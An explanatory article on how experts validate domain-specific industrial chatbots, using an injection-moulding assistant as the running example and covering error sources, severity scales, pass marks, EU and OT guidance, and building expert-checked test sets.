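# Human expert validation of domain-specific chatbots in industry and other high-stakes settings

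## What a technical chatbot is and where people check it

A domain-specific chatbot is a conversational system built on a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) and adapted to one technical field with documents, software tools or further training. Companies and public bodies now use these chatbots to answer questions about machines, safety rules, medicines and law. A wrong answer in these fields can injure someone or stop a plant, so whoever deploys the chatbot needs to validate it, which means gathering evidence that it is good enough for specific uses, users and conditions.

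Much of the validation comes from people. In expert review, people qualified in the field judge the chatbot's answers. "Human in the loop" is a wider term for any arrangement that requires a person's judgement, either when testing the system or before someone acts on its answers. An engineer who grades two hundred answers in an office and an operator who reads one answer beside a running machine are both humans in the loop, though their jobs are very different.

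### A question from the moulding floor

Injection moulding makes plastic parts by forcing molten resin into a mould under pressure and letting it cool. Sometimes the resin does not fill the mould and the part comes out incomplete, a defect called a short shot. *Toward Knowledge-Guided AI for Inverse Design in Manufacturing* (2025) lists it as a common defect, along with warpage and burrs (overflowed material). Operators usually deal with such defects by repeatedly inspecting parts and adjusting the machine, relying on experience. The industry is losing this experience as veterans retire, and the remaining workers often speak different languages. In *IM-Chat*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe a chatbot they built in South Korea to pass this experience on.

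Suppose an operator types, "Parts are coming out incomplete. Which setting should I change?" In a system built like IM-Chat, the software first combines the question and the earlier conversation into a structured request, translating it into English if necessary. A classifier labels whether the request is about injection moulding. If it is, a planning module writes a short list of steps and names a tool for each. An execution module carries out the first step, and a supervising module then returns "respond" if the results so far are enough to answer the question, or "replan" if they aren't. Each module is a language model with its own written instructions.

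The first step for this question would probably be to check the troubleshooting table, which Lee and colleagues compiled from interviews with moulding experts, industry charts and technical books. For each defect, the table shows whether to increase (+) or decrease (−) a setting and gives the setting a priority number, with 1 the most important. The system uses the table through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages from chosen documents and the model writes its answer from them. To find the passages, the software converts each section of the table into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. It converts the question the same way and retrieves the two sections whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

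The machine's operating manual runs to 227 pages, so the search there has two rounds. The software takes the 20 pages closest to the question and then picks seven of them, one at a time, each time choosing the page D with the highest value of

λ · sim(D, Q) − (1 − λ) · max sim(D, S)

Here Q is the question, S is the set of pages already chosen, "sim" is the similarity of two embeddings, and "max" takes the largest similarity to any page in S. The first term raises a page's score for similarity to the question, the second lowers it for similarity to a page already chosen, and λ sets the balance between them.

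If the operator wants specific values, the plan can call a numerical tool. IM-Chat uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a plausible set of numbers. The operator has to supply the temperature and humidity of both the machine and the factory. The tool then generates 64 candidate sets of ten settings: three injection speeds, three pressures, three positions and a hold time. A second model estimates the chance that each set will yield a good part, and the system selects the set with the highest estimate. A reporting module condenses everything into a short answer in the operator's language.

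### Where the answer can go wrong

The search may fetch the wrong passage, because it ranks text by similarity of meaning and does not check whether a page applies. A page about another resin can rank highly. The classifier is also a risk, because it is instructed to treat doubtful requests as unrelated to moulding. Those requests go to a module that can only search the web, so a loosely worded question might never reach the manual. Lee and colleagues report that vague questions tended to produce poorer answers, and sometimes none.

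A chatbot may also retrieve the right passage and misread it. In a small test across languages, Lee and colleagues asked how to adjust injection speed to reduce burrs. The Korean, Thai and Vietnamese answers put the third-stage speed first, then the second, then the first, while the English answer gave the reverse order. The paper still describes the results as consistent across languages, which suggests that readers can easily miss a swapped sequence in a fluent answer.

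The system can also choose the wrong tool. Lee and colleagues saw this most often when they ran it on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old by then, and current models may well do better. The numerical tool takes the four weather readings and a label for good or defective product, but nothing about the particular defect. If the system calls only this tool in the short-shot case, it will return settings for good parts in today's humidity without diagnosing the incomplete ones.

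The chatbot's answer can omit a warning that is in the manual. The manual lists checks to make before operation, on lubrication, hydraulics and mould alignment, but the reporting module is instructed to keep only the most relevant information and avoid elaboration. Lee and colleagues report no case of a missing warning, but they asked their experts to score relevance and correctness, and an answer can score well on both while omitting a warning.

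Finally, advice that is right in general may be wrong for the machine in question. Suppose the advice is to raise the injection pressure. This is useless on a press already at its maximum, and on another press it may fix short shots but cause burrs. *Toward Knowledge-Guided AI for Inverse Design in Manufacturing* lists the limits that such advice must stay within: the machine's maximum pressure, the material's temperature and cooling ranges, the minimum thickness that a viscous resin can fill, and mould compatibility.

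The system's own checks would not reliably stop any of these errors. The planning module's instructions describe information from the tools as accurate and needing no review, and the supervising module tests whether there is enough material, not whether it is true.

### Scoring an answer

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with software that scores the chatbot's answers, so nobody has to read them. For the moulding assistant, it might contain a hundred questions about defects and settings, and the developer could rerun it after every change to the system.

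In many benchmarks, software compares the chatbot's answers with gold answers, which are reference answers that experts have approved. An invented example for the short-shot question is "Raise injection pressure before changing hold time."

A text-overlap metric, such as BLEU or ROUGE, counts the words or phrases that an answer shares with the gold answer. The wrong advice "Lower injection pressure before changing hold time" shares six of the seven words in the gold answer above, while the correct advice "Turn up the pressure first and leave hold time until afterwards" shares only three. Lee and colleagues rejected both metrics for their evaluation because they considered surface similarity a poor guide to technical accuracy.

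An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade another model's answers. It can recognise a paraphrase that a count of matching words would miss, but its grade depends on the material it is given. The judge in the IM-Chat study received the question and the answer, but not the manual or a gold answer.

A rubric is a written set of scoring criteria that both human experts and LLM judges can use. For the short-shot question, it might give separate marks for the setting named, the direction of the change and whether the answer includes any necessary warning, because a single mark out of ten would not show which of these was wrong.

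### Three points at which a person can check

Before release, experts score a sample of answers with the manual open and time to think. If they find a mistake, the developer can correct the table, rewrite an instruction or hold the system back, which benefits every later user. The sample cannot show how operators will word their questions at the machine or what they will do with the replies. An expert who approves one answer also has not checked the other answers the system may give to the same question. When Lee and colleagues gave the numerical tool identical temperature and humidity readings in four languages, they got three different sets of settings, with a first injection speed of 38 in the Korean answer and 20 in the others. The tool starts each time from fresh noise, so the sets can differ and all three may still make good parts.

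The operator or a supervisor reads the chatbot's answer before deciding whether to adjust the machine. This person can see what no test set contained, such as the resin in the hopper, the pressure gauge and the wear on the mould. They also need a source to check the answer against. *Knowledge sharing in manufacturing using LLM-powered tools* (2024) describes a chatbot for a detergent factory that displays the document sections behind each answer so that operators can compare the two. Operators may still skip this comparison because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

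After release, someone reads samples of real conversations and follows up complaints and scrapped batches. Only this check can catch the effects of changes made after the tests, such as a new resin, a revised manual or an updated language model. It comes too late to prevent a damaged part or an injured hand if the first bad answer causes one. A log without complaints is also hard to interpret, because operators may have ignored the advice, or nobody may have connected it with the scrap. The detergent factory's system has a related check on its sources. When operators report a new problem and its cause, expert operators review the report before it is added to the documents the chatbot uses to answer questions.

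A little arithmetic shows why evidence about one point cannot stand in for evidence about another. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, and c the catch rate, the share of those wrong answers that a reviewer notices and stops. The share of all answers that are wrong and still get through is

e × (1 − c)

Testing before release estimates e and gives no information about c. Suppose 4% of answers are wrong and operators catch three quarters of them, so that 1% get through. A better model halves the errors to 2%, but operators who now see fewer mistakes relax and catch only half. The result is still 1%. (The figures are invented.)

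Multiplying an error rate from one study by a catch rate from another is also risky. Expert review tends to remove the glaring mistakes first, so the operator is left with the plausible ones. A catch rate measured on glaring mistakes will be too high for plausible ones. Review after release can reveal that the estimates were off, but only if someone traces the bad outcome back to the chatbot's answer.

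### What manufacturing research reports about people's roles

Published research on manufacturing rarely specifies which of these jobs the person is supposed to do, according to *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing* (2026), a scoping review (a survey of what a field has studied) by Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim. They searched five databases for English-language publications from 2017 to 2026. From 1,086 initial records, they kept 180 studies, of which 76 applied a language model or other generative AI in a manufacturing setting. The database figures add up to 1,083 rather than 1,086, and the six fields of application below add up to 75 rather than 76, but these discrepancies are too small to affect the overall findings.

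| Field of application | Studies | Weakness that Sadeqi Bajestani and colleagues note |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and control | 21 | Inconsistent checking of outputs during operation |
| Planning and scheduling | 15 | Limited handling of uncertainty |
| Production | 14 | Safe execution needs links to machine data or simulation |
| Design and simulation | 11 | Mostly prototypes, with a risk of invented content |
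| Repair and maintenance | 8 | Few validated field studies |
| Training and education | 6 | Limited evaluation of outcomes |

An assistant for short shots would fall between monitoring and control, the most studied field, and repair and maintenance, one of the least studied. The reviewers did not find consistent validation in either field.

Sadeqi Bajestani and colleagues find that operators typically write the prompts or supervise passively. The studies they reviewed often mention a human in the loop but seldom define how that person's judgement enters the decision or how corrections get back into the system. The review does not count studies by role, so the percentage behind "typically" is unknown. Its search required the word "human" or "operator" in the title, abstract or keywords. This selected the studies most likely to discuss people's roles, so the rest of the literature is probably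 vaguer. However, the reviewers excluded conference papers, where some relevant work may have appeared.

Chatbots repeatedly state wrong answers with confidence across applications, and the safeguards that some studies build in don't carry over to other problems. The field also lacks shared benchmarks and criteria for validation, so readers can rarely compare systems. A plant manager choosing between two moulding assistants, for example, would get little help from their published scores.

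Sadeqi Bajestani and colleagues respond by proposing a design. Live machine data feed a simulation, the language model turns the results into a recommendation, and an operator approves or adjusts it before anything reaches the machine. The design relies heavily on the operator's check, and the reviewers warn that tired or inexperienced operators may accept bad advice. Their list of quality measures includes BLEU and ROUGE, the two metrics that Lee and colleagues found unfit for judging technical answers. They present the design as a synthesis of the literature and do not claim to have validated it. They plan to try it first on a form of metal 3D printing that builds parts with a welding arc.

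## Setting the permitted use, the possible harms and the pass mark

Before drafting test questions, the plant should write down who will use the chatbot, what they may do with its answers, which questions it must refuse, and what harm the worst wrong answer could cause. This determines what the tests have to show.

### Writing down the permitted use

An invented statement for the moulding assistant might read: "Trained operators may ask about defects in finished parts. They may change injection speed, pressure and hold time within the limits locked into the press. They may not open a guard or restart a press after an alarm because of an answer. The chatbot must refuse questions about guards, interlocks, electrical work and trapped hot resin, and must refer the operator to the shift supervisor." (An interlock is a device that stops the machine when someone opens a guard.)

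Bad advice on pressure produces scrap on a press with locked limits, but could damage the mould on a press without them. The same chatbot can therefore be acceptable on one press and unacceptable on another. Tests for trained operators are also weak evidence that it is acceptable for a temporary worker who doesn't know what an interlock is.

The plant needs a separate rule for which questions the chatbot must refuse. IM-Chat's classifier sorts questions by subject, and a filter like that would let through "How do I run the press with the gate open?" because the question is about moulding. The plant has to define forbidden questions by what a person would do with the answer. It should also expect some of them to be worded innocently, such as "The gate sensor keeps tripping, how do I stop it?" The plant also needs a limit on wrongful refusals, because a chatbot that refuses everything makes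 no severe errors but is useless.

The statement has to match what the supplier tells users elsewhere. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, commenting on draft EU guidelines, warns that a disclaimer against high-risk uses will not keep a system out of the high-risk class if its marketing or examples imply such uses.

Assessors can easily name the wrong worst case. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partners, includes a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk it lists is that the company might replace equipment too early, but a missed failure would surely be worse. The success measures are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness.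 A company could meet all of them in a year when a missed failure injured somebody.

### A severity scale

The guide describes harms that a severity scale could include but does not rank them. It quotes a definition of safety from NIST, the US standards institute, that covers death, injury, occupational illness, damage to equipment or property, and damage to the environment. It also lists production halts as a possible result of false information from an AI system. An invented scale for the moulding assistant could rank these harms as follows.

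| Level | What could follow if someone acted on the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few lost minutes | The chatbot cites the wrong page of the manual |
| 2 | Scrap or a short delay | It reverses the order of the injection speeds, and a batch comes out with burrs |
| 3 | A stopped line or minor repair | It gives too long a lubrication interval, and the press stops for a shift |
| 4 | Major damage or a legal breach | It advises closing a misaligned mould, or pouring used hydraulic oil down a drain |
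| 5 | Injury or death | It tells the operator to reach past an open guard to free a part |

Levels 4 and 5 are severe errors, meaning answers that could cause injury, major damage or a legal breach if someone acted on them. The plant should define "major" with a figure, such as a repair cost, because its experts are otherwise likely to disagree about whether damage such as a broken mould counts.

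Experts rate an error by its consequences, which may have little to do with how wrong the text looks. If a chatbot says to lower the pressure when it should be raised, the advice is backwards, but within locked limits it only produces some scrap. An answer about purging (flushing old resin out of the machine) can be correct in every sentence and still belong at level 5 because it doesn't tell the operator to wear a face shield.

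Raters should also assume that the operator follows the chatbot's answer. If they rate an error as less severe because a sensible person would notice it, and the plant then adjusts for the share of errors that operators catch, it counts the operator's check twice.

### From tolerable harm to a pass mark

A limit on severe errors can start from the harm that the plant is prepared to tolerate. Let N be the number of answers the chatbot gives in a year, s the share that are severe errors, c the catch rate for those errors, and h the chance that acting on one actually causes the harm. The expected number of harmful events a year is

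N × s × (1 − c) × h

If the plant will tolerate at most T events a year, then s must satisfy

s ≤ T / (N × (1 − c) × h)

In an invented example for injuries, a chatbot gives 20,000 answers a year, a followed error has a one-in-twenty chance of injuring someone, and the tolerance is one injury in ten years, so T is 0.1. Nobody has measured the catch rate, so the cautious choice is c = 0. The limit is then 0.1 / (20,000 × 0.05), or one severe error in 10,000 answers. If operators caught half of these errors, the limit would be one in 5,000. Releasing an imperfect system implies a tolerable number of injuries, though managers may dislike writing it down.

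A small panel of experts cannot read enough answers to confirm a rate that low. It makes more sense for testers to concentrate on the questions that the permitted use excludes. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 questions concern guards, electrical work or hot resin, and the chatbot must refuse them all. The limit of two dangerous answers a year is then one in 500 of these questions, so testers can look for a failure rate twenty times higher.

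This only works if the plant has identified the hazardous questions correctly. The chatbot might answer a routine question about short shots by advising someone to clean a hot nozzle, so experts also have to rate the severity of errors in answers to routine questions.

The finished pass mark has several parts, and a chatbot must meet all of them. For example:

- At most one hazardous question in 500 gets an answer instead of a refusal.
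- Experts find no severe error in the sample of routine answers.
- At least 95% of routine answers are correct.
- The chatbot wrongly refuses at most 5% of routine questions.

These numbers are also invented. The plant should set its own before it sees any results, because a team that knows its chatbot scored 93% is likely to find reasons to set the pass mark at 90%.

### Why average accuracy cannot be the pass mark

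Suppose two chatbots each answer 1,000 questions. The first gets 970 right, and its 30 errors would all cause scrap. The second gets 990 right, but four of its ten errors tell the operator to reach past an open guard. A pass mark of 98% would reject the first and accept the second.

The average also depends on the mix of questions. If 950 questions are routine and 50 are hazardous, a chatbot that handles every routine question correctly but only 20 of the hazardous ones scores 97%. Adding more routine questions would raise the score without any change to the chatbot.

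Weighting errors by severity, say 100 points for a possible injury and one for scrap, is better than counting them equally, but a developer could still offset a new injury error by removing 100 scrap errors. A separate limit on injury errors prevents this.

Average accuracy is still useful for other purposes, such as checking whether a recent change to the chatbot helped. Severe errors should be rare, so their count in a modest sample depends heavily on luck, while accuracy over several hundred answers is steadier. CISA and ASD's ACSC also treat performance and safety separately. They advise companies to set thresholds for both and to return to non-AI systems if outputs fall below them, but they suggest no figures.

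### The 2025 guidance on operational technology

Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The joint guide, published in December 2025, is voluntary and written for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Many moulding plants are not critical infrastructure, but they face much the same problem.

CISA and ASD's ACSC classify uses of AI with the Purdue model, which arranges a plant's devices and networks in levels. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, supervision of a single line at level 2 and supervision of the whole site at level 3. Business networks are at levels 4 and 5. According to the agencies, predictive machine-learning models are typically used at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

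The moulding assistant does not fit this description neatly. Its software can run on the business network with no connection to the press, but the operator reads its answer and adjusts the press by hand. Keeping the software off the control network limits the direct harm that a malfunction or an attacker can do to the machine, but does not protect against a wrong answer that the operator believes.

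Three of the risks in the guide bear directly on the pass mark:

- Drift, the loss of accuracy over time as data or production processes change. A chatbot that answers from documents can suffer this with no change in the model, for example when the plant switches resin and nobody updates the troubleshooting table.
- Operator overload. The agencies are thinking of false alarms that distract people and lead to further mistakes. Long or doubtful answers at a running press could plausibly have a similar effect.
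- Dependence. Operators may miss safety information that the AI missed, and may lose the skill to run equipment without it.

Dependence is a particular problem for a system like IM-Chat, which is meant to replace the knowledge of retiring experts. The people best able to notice a wrong answer are leaving, so staff could catch a smaller share of errors even if the chatbot stays the same. The guide's risk table lists only staff education as a remedy for dependence, which includes teaching people to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses.

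Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", where OT is operational technology. Read literally, this covers a model that makes the decision but not one that advises the person who makes it. According to the same passage, however, false information given to decision makers can lead to unsafe operating conditions, so a cautious plant operator would put questions about safety decisions on the chatbot's refusal list.

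In section 3.3 of the guide, the agencies advise companies to test first on infrastructure built for tests, then on more realistic non-production systems that include real hardware, and to continue testing in production only "after sufficient testing in a non-production environment". They do not define "sufficient", so a plant needs a pass mark to define it. A plant might test the moulding assistant first in an office, then at an idle press, and then during a supervised shift.

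In section 4.1, on human oversight, the agencies want operators and engineers involved in decisions, especially critical ones. If a system only gives recommendations, a company can pass these through its existing procedure for approving changes. The agencies urge more caution with systems that directly influence control, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They also ask companies to log inputs and outputs and to learn in which conditions the system fails. They say human oversight helps to detect and correct errors but cite no measurements, so a plant cannot use the guide to estimate what share of errors its staff would catch.

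Under Section 4.2, an AI system should have "failsafe mechanisms" that let it fail without disrupting critical operations. Companies should add the new ways the system can fail to their existing safety and incident procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing it. On the moulding floor, this could be as simple as a printed troubleshooting table beside the press and a supervisor who can switch the chatbot off.

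### What EU law demands

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

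Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify what share of a system's errors human overseers must catch, or how to measure it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes effective oversight as a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess. A firm could provide a stop button, a warning about automation bias and a training course without knowing whether its operators catch any errors.

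An AI system can become high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can be used in an area listed in Annex III, which includes critical infrastructure and employment, according to the law firm William Fry. It can also be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale.

Most cases in a factory depend on the meaning of "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed that meaning in July 2026. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, quality control or similar tasks do not qualify. The exception is any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a supplier cannot exclude its chatbot just by calling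 it an assistant.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) uses gas appliances to illustrate what counts as a safety component. Software that optimises combustion qualifies if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, but software that only schedules the heating does not. The danger must be more than theoretical, and purely financial loss and inconvenience are excluded. Errors at levels 1 and 2 of the severity scale, and many at level 3, would therefore normally fall below the legal threshold.

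It is less clear how the Act treats damage to property alone. The amended definition of a safety component mentions property, but the new exception for failures mentions only health and safety. The draft guidelines predate the Omnibus, so they cannot resolve this. They are also not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission notes in its companion *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

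None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union postponed the start date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for the product route. Most systems already on the market by then will stay exempt until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether replacing the language model in an existing chatbot would count as such a change.

### Machinery under separate rules

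Machines such as moulding presses come under a different law, the EU's Machinery Regulation, which the Omnibus moved to a part of the AI Act's product list where most of the Act does not apply. Article 14 will therefore not apply directly to AI in machinery, a reading the law firm Cooley shares. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

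The AI Act and the machinery rules should offer similar protection. A developer can already design to the text of Article 14 of the AI Act, but the matching machinery requirements are still to come. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on standards adopted under the AI Act.

The machinery route also covers the plant's duties less fully. The European Union requires the new rules to reflect the Act's design requirements and four further articles, on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, all of which concern the provider. This requirement leaves out the articles on the duties of the firm that uses the system, so the plant may still largely decide for itself who reads the answers and what training they have.

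### Plant chatbots outside these duties

The table is an interpretation of how the rules apply to some typical cases. Each product-route entry assumes that the law requires an outside assessment of the product.

| Chatbot | Probable position |
|---|---|
| Searches manuals and shift reports for office staff | Outside |
| Advises operators on short shots within locked limits | Outside, because it assists users and its failure causes scrap |
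| Comes from the machine builder as part of the press and explains how to clear a jam | Possibly a safety component, under the machinery rules from August 2028 |
| Forms part of a gas-monitoring product and warns staff of an explosive atmosphere | Safety component, under Article 14 from August 2028 |
| Ranks job applicants | Annex III use, under Article 14 from December 2027 |

A chatbot that a plant builds for itself from its machines' manuals is hard to classify. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats a safety component as something that is, or is intended to be, part of a regulated product. An add-on or remote service can qualify, but the plant's own chatbot is probably not part of the machines it covers. It could therefore give level 5 advice about a guard and still fall outside Article 14, so a plant should not substitute the chatbot's legal class for the severity scale.

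Article 4 of the EU AI Act, as amended, still applies to ordinary plant chatbots. Providers and deployers of any AI system must take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who use it, taking into account their training and the context. Providers and deployers do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

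## Building a test set with experts

To apply a pass mark such as 95% correct on routine questions, a plant needs a set of questions and agreed answers to compare with the chatbot's. *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (Singh, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Miami University in Ohio did this work for a safety-training chatbot. They wrote 60 questions about a collaborative robot (an arm built to work alongside people), 51 about a computer-controlled lathe and 42 about a manual milling machine.

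### Collecting the questions

The Miami team went through each machine's official manuals and wrote questions about situations that operators and trainees would face. One easy question is "What is a pinch hazard in robot operation?" A few people can do this work in an office, and nearly every question will have an answer in the documents. But the questions use the manual's vocabulary. A new operator may not know the term "pinch hazard" and might instead ask, "Can I hold the part while the arm comes down?"

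Singh and colleagues note that keyword search, which looks for matching terms in the documents, works best when users repeat technical terms exactly. Questions taken from a manual probably do this more often than questions from the floor, so testing with them may overstate how well a chatbot that uses keyword search performs. The Miami team's final version uses keyword search. A later blind comparison by experts could not reveal this problem because it reused ten of the same questions and included no front-line operators.

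It is better to start with questions that people have actually asked. Shift logs, maintenance tickets and a pilot version of the chatbot supply operators' real wording, and whoever compiles the set should keep the misspellings and missing details. Interviews add questions that nobody writes down. An experienced machine setter, for example, can say what new staff get wrong and which mistakes have hurt someone. The manuals can then fill the gaps, especially on hazards that rarely come up.

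In an older example of mixing sources, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested *SemiKong*, a language model for semiconductor manufacturing, with 737 questions from their company's experts, 150 from ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists, and 100 from ChatGPT. Company experts reviewed all the questions. They also mapped the manufacturing process, from broad stages such as patterning down to particular kinds of etching (removing material from a wafer), and filed each question under the part it covered. A moulding plant could sort its questions by defect and machine part in the same way, which would reveal gaps such as having twenty questions on short shots and none on hydraulics.

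### Writing and checking the gold answers

Each gold answer needs a source passage that a second person can open and read. Singh and colleagues, the Miami team, split their manuals and safety regulations into sections and named each file with the document, section title and original page range. Safety professionals from partner companies and researchers in fields such as occupational safety then reviewed the questions and answers, and the team revised them for clarity, precision and relevance. The team does not report how many answers changed, so it is hard to judge how many problems the review found.

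It did not catch every error. One of the harder robot questions is about the external connection ports, and its gold answer includes a 10-amp fuse, which isn't a port. A chatbot that correctly named every port but left out the fuse could lose the mark.

A second expert is more likely to find such mistakes if they answer the question from the documents before seeing the first expert's answer. Someone who starts with a plausible answer and a page number will tend to agree with it. If the two experts disagree, the question or the manual itself may be wrong, and the plant should settle this before testing. Here is an invented example of a finished entry for the moulding assistant.

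| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | "parts not full again, what do i change first" |
| Origin | Night-shift log, wording unchanged |
| Gold answer | Raise injection pressure within the locked limits before changing hold time |
| Also acceptable | Asks whether the press is already at its maximum pressure |
| Source | Troubleshooting table, "short shot", revision 4 |
| Difficulty | Easy: one passage is enough |
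| Severity of the worst likely error | Level 2 |
| Author and checker | Two named experts |
| Use | Held back for the final test |

Experts can also help write the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues asked their experts to score draft answers from two language models and explain each score. Machine-learning researchers then turned the explanations into six criteria for an LLM judge: clarity, practicality, brevity, logical order, a tone suited to one engineer advising another, and good use of examples. This procedure is sensible because experts often find it easier to criticise an answer than to list criteria in the abstract. However, none of the six criteria measures correctness, so a plant that copies the procedure should add criteria for correctness and safety.

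### Labelling difficulty and severity

Singh and colleagues call a question easy if one section of a manual normally answers it, and harder if the answer combines several sections. They rated 23 of the 60 robot questions easy, 30 moderate and 7 challenging. A single answer moves the score on the challenging questions by 14 percentage points, so the set can barely measure how well the chatbot handles them.

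Difficulty labels deserve some suspicion. Nguyen and colleagues report 100 easy, 737 medium and 150 hard questions, which exactly match the numbers from ChatGPT, the company's experts and ResearchGate, respectively. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the labels may only show where each question came from.

Test questions need a label for severity, separate from difficulty, because a wrong answer to an easy question can be dangerous. Someone could lose a finger because of a wrong answer to the easy question about pinch hazards, while a wrong answer to the hard question about ports would usually waste only a few minutes. Singh and colleagues report no severity labels, so a reader cannot tell whether the chatbot's errors were dangerous or merely wasted time.

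### When a language model writes the questions

Experts are expensive, so some developers have a language model write the questions and use experts to design and check the process. *IndustrialKnowEval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 43,282 questions built this way, covering seven sectors from aerospace to metallurgy. Seven company specialists, one per sector, and fifteen researchers defined four levels of question and helped write the instructions for each. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus model then wrote one question per level from each of 12,151 passages in papers, standards and textbooks.

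Of the 48,604 questions that Qwen-Plus wrote, automated checks removed 3,100 and human reviewers removed another 2,222. A further 7,266 entered the set only after revision, so roughly a quarter of the questions did not pass as first written.

The rejected questions included 745 that nobody could answer without the original document, such as one about the measured efficiency of a particular prototype transformer. Two experts independently looked for such questions, and either could exclude one. Some still remained in the test set. One was about which threats to mine safety "TOPSIS analysis" (a method of ranking options) identified, and 14 of the 18 models tested got it wrong. Wang and colleagues concede that the answer depends on the result of one specific assessment.

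The best model in the test was GPT-6-sol, from OpenAI, with an overall score of 83%. GPT-5 followed with 77%.

| Level | Form of answer | GPT-6-sol | Average of 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | One correct option | 90% | 70% |
| Comprehension | One correct option | 93% | 78% |
| Reasoning | Several correct options, all required | 73% | 51% |
| Engineering application | Free text, scored by an LLM judge | 76% | 69% |

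The levels describe kinds of thinking, not degrees of difficulty. Strict marking also explains much of why the reasoning scores were low. When Wang and colleagues gave partial credit for partly correct selections, the average rose from 51% to 85%. But reasoning was still harder than comprehension when they rewrote a sample so that both types of question had one correct option.

The most useful result for a plant is that GPT-6-sol got 26% of the memory questions that asked for a specific value wrong, compared with 4% to 7% for other memory questions. Operators often want specific values, such as a temperature or a torque. But the models had no manuals to consult, and GPT-6-sol ran with its extended reasoning switched off, so these scores cannot predict how well a chatbot with the right documents would do. The mix of questions is also far from what a troubleshooting assistant would get, since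 only 483 of the 43,282 questions (about 1%) are about fault diagnosis.

### Questions that have no answer in the documents

Operators often ask questions that can't be answered from the manuals, but a test set drawn from manuals contains few of them, so the plant should add some deliberately. A question may concern a resin that no document covers, omit a detail that the answer depends on, or assume something false about the machine. The gold answer should then say what is missing, ask for it, or refer the operator to a supervisor. Without such questions, a chatbot that always guesses can score as well as one that withholds an answer when it lacks the information to give one.

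Nobody planned for this when building the Miami set, which *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reused to compare ways of giving a chatbot its documents. Some of the chatbots correctly replied that they could not determine the answer from the text. The LLM judge marked these replies wrong because the gold answer assumed facts from elsewhere. The paper recommends a separate score for whether a chatbot states that the evidence is missing.

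The mismatch has two likely causes. The original gold answers could rest on safety regulations as well as manuals, while the later study supplied only the three manuals. Much safety information also sits in diagrams, icons and warning labels, which software loses when it extracts the text, so an expert with the printed manual sees information that the chatbot doesn't get. Checkers should therefore look at the text the chatbot will receive. If a fact appears only in a picture, the plant can add it to the text or keep the question to test whether the chatbot says it lacks the information.

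### How often gold answers are wrong

There seem to be no independent audits of industrial test sets, but recent audits of scientific and general ones found faults often enough to matter. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes an audit that removed 5.3% of 69,168 test questions. The share removed ranged from 0.6% in one set to 18.2% in a medical one. These figures probably understate the share of faulty questions, because the audit could not detect faults in questions for which all the selected models gave the answer marked correct.

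Reference answers to difficult questions appear to be wrong more often. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. In 16, the reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition of the exam, cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the original chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong. These questions are far more obscure than most questions about a moulding press, so a plant's own error rate may not be as high.

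A gold answer can also be defensible but too narrow. One question on metal fatigue in the physics review requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The gold answer assumes ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that uses it is marked wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes such ambiguous questions from wrong answer keys and from grading errors, in which software misreads a correct answer.

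Even a small share of wrong gold answers can change whether a chatbot passes. If 5.3% of them are wrong, a flawless chatbot scores about 94.7% and fails a pass mark of 95%. The more dangerous error occurs when a chatbot repeats a mistake in the gold answer and gets credit for it. If the limit is one failure in 500 hazardous questions, a single wrong gold answer could change the result in either direction.

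Language models can help find the faults. The simplest method is to run several models on the set and reread the questions that nearly all of them fail. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes how this exposed two wrong keys in a 28-question statistics exam. In *IndustrialKnowEval*, at least 12 of the 18 models chose the same wrong option on about 2,200 of the multiple-choice questions (6.8%). The models may share an error on some of these questions, and others may have a wrong key, so experts would do well to start there. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used a more elaborate statistical model of which systems answer which questions correctly. Of the questions it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

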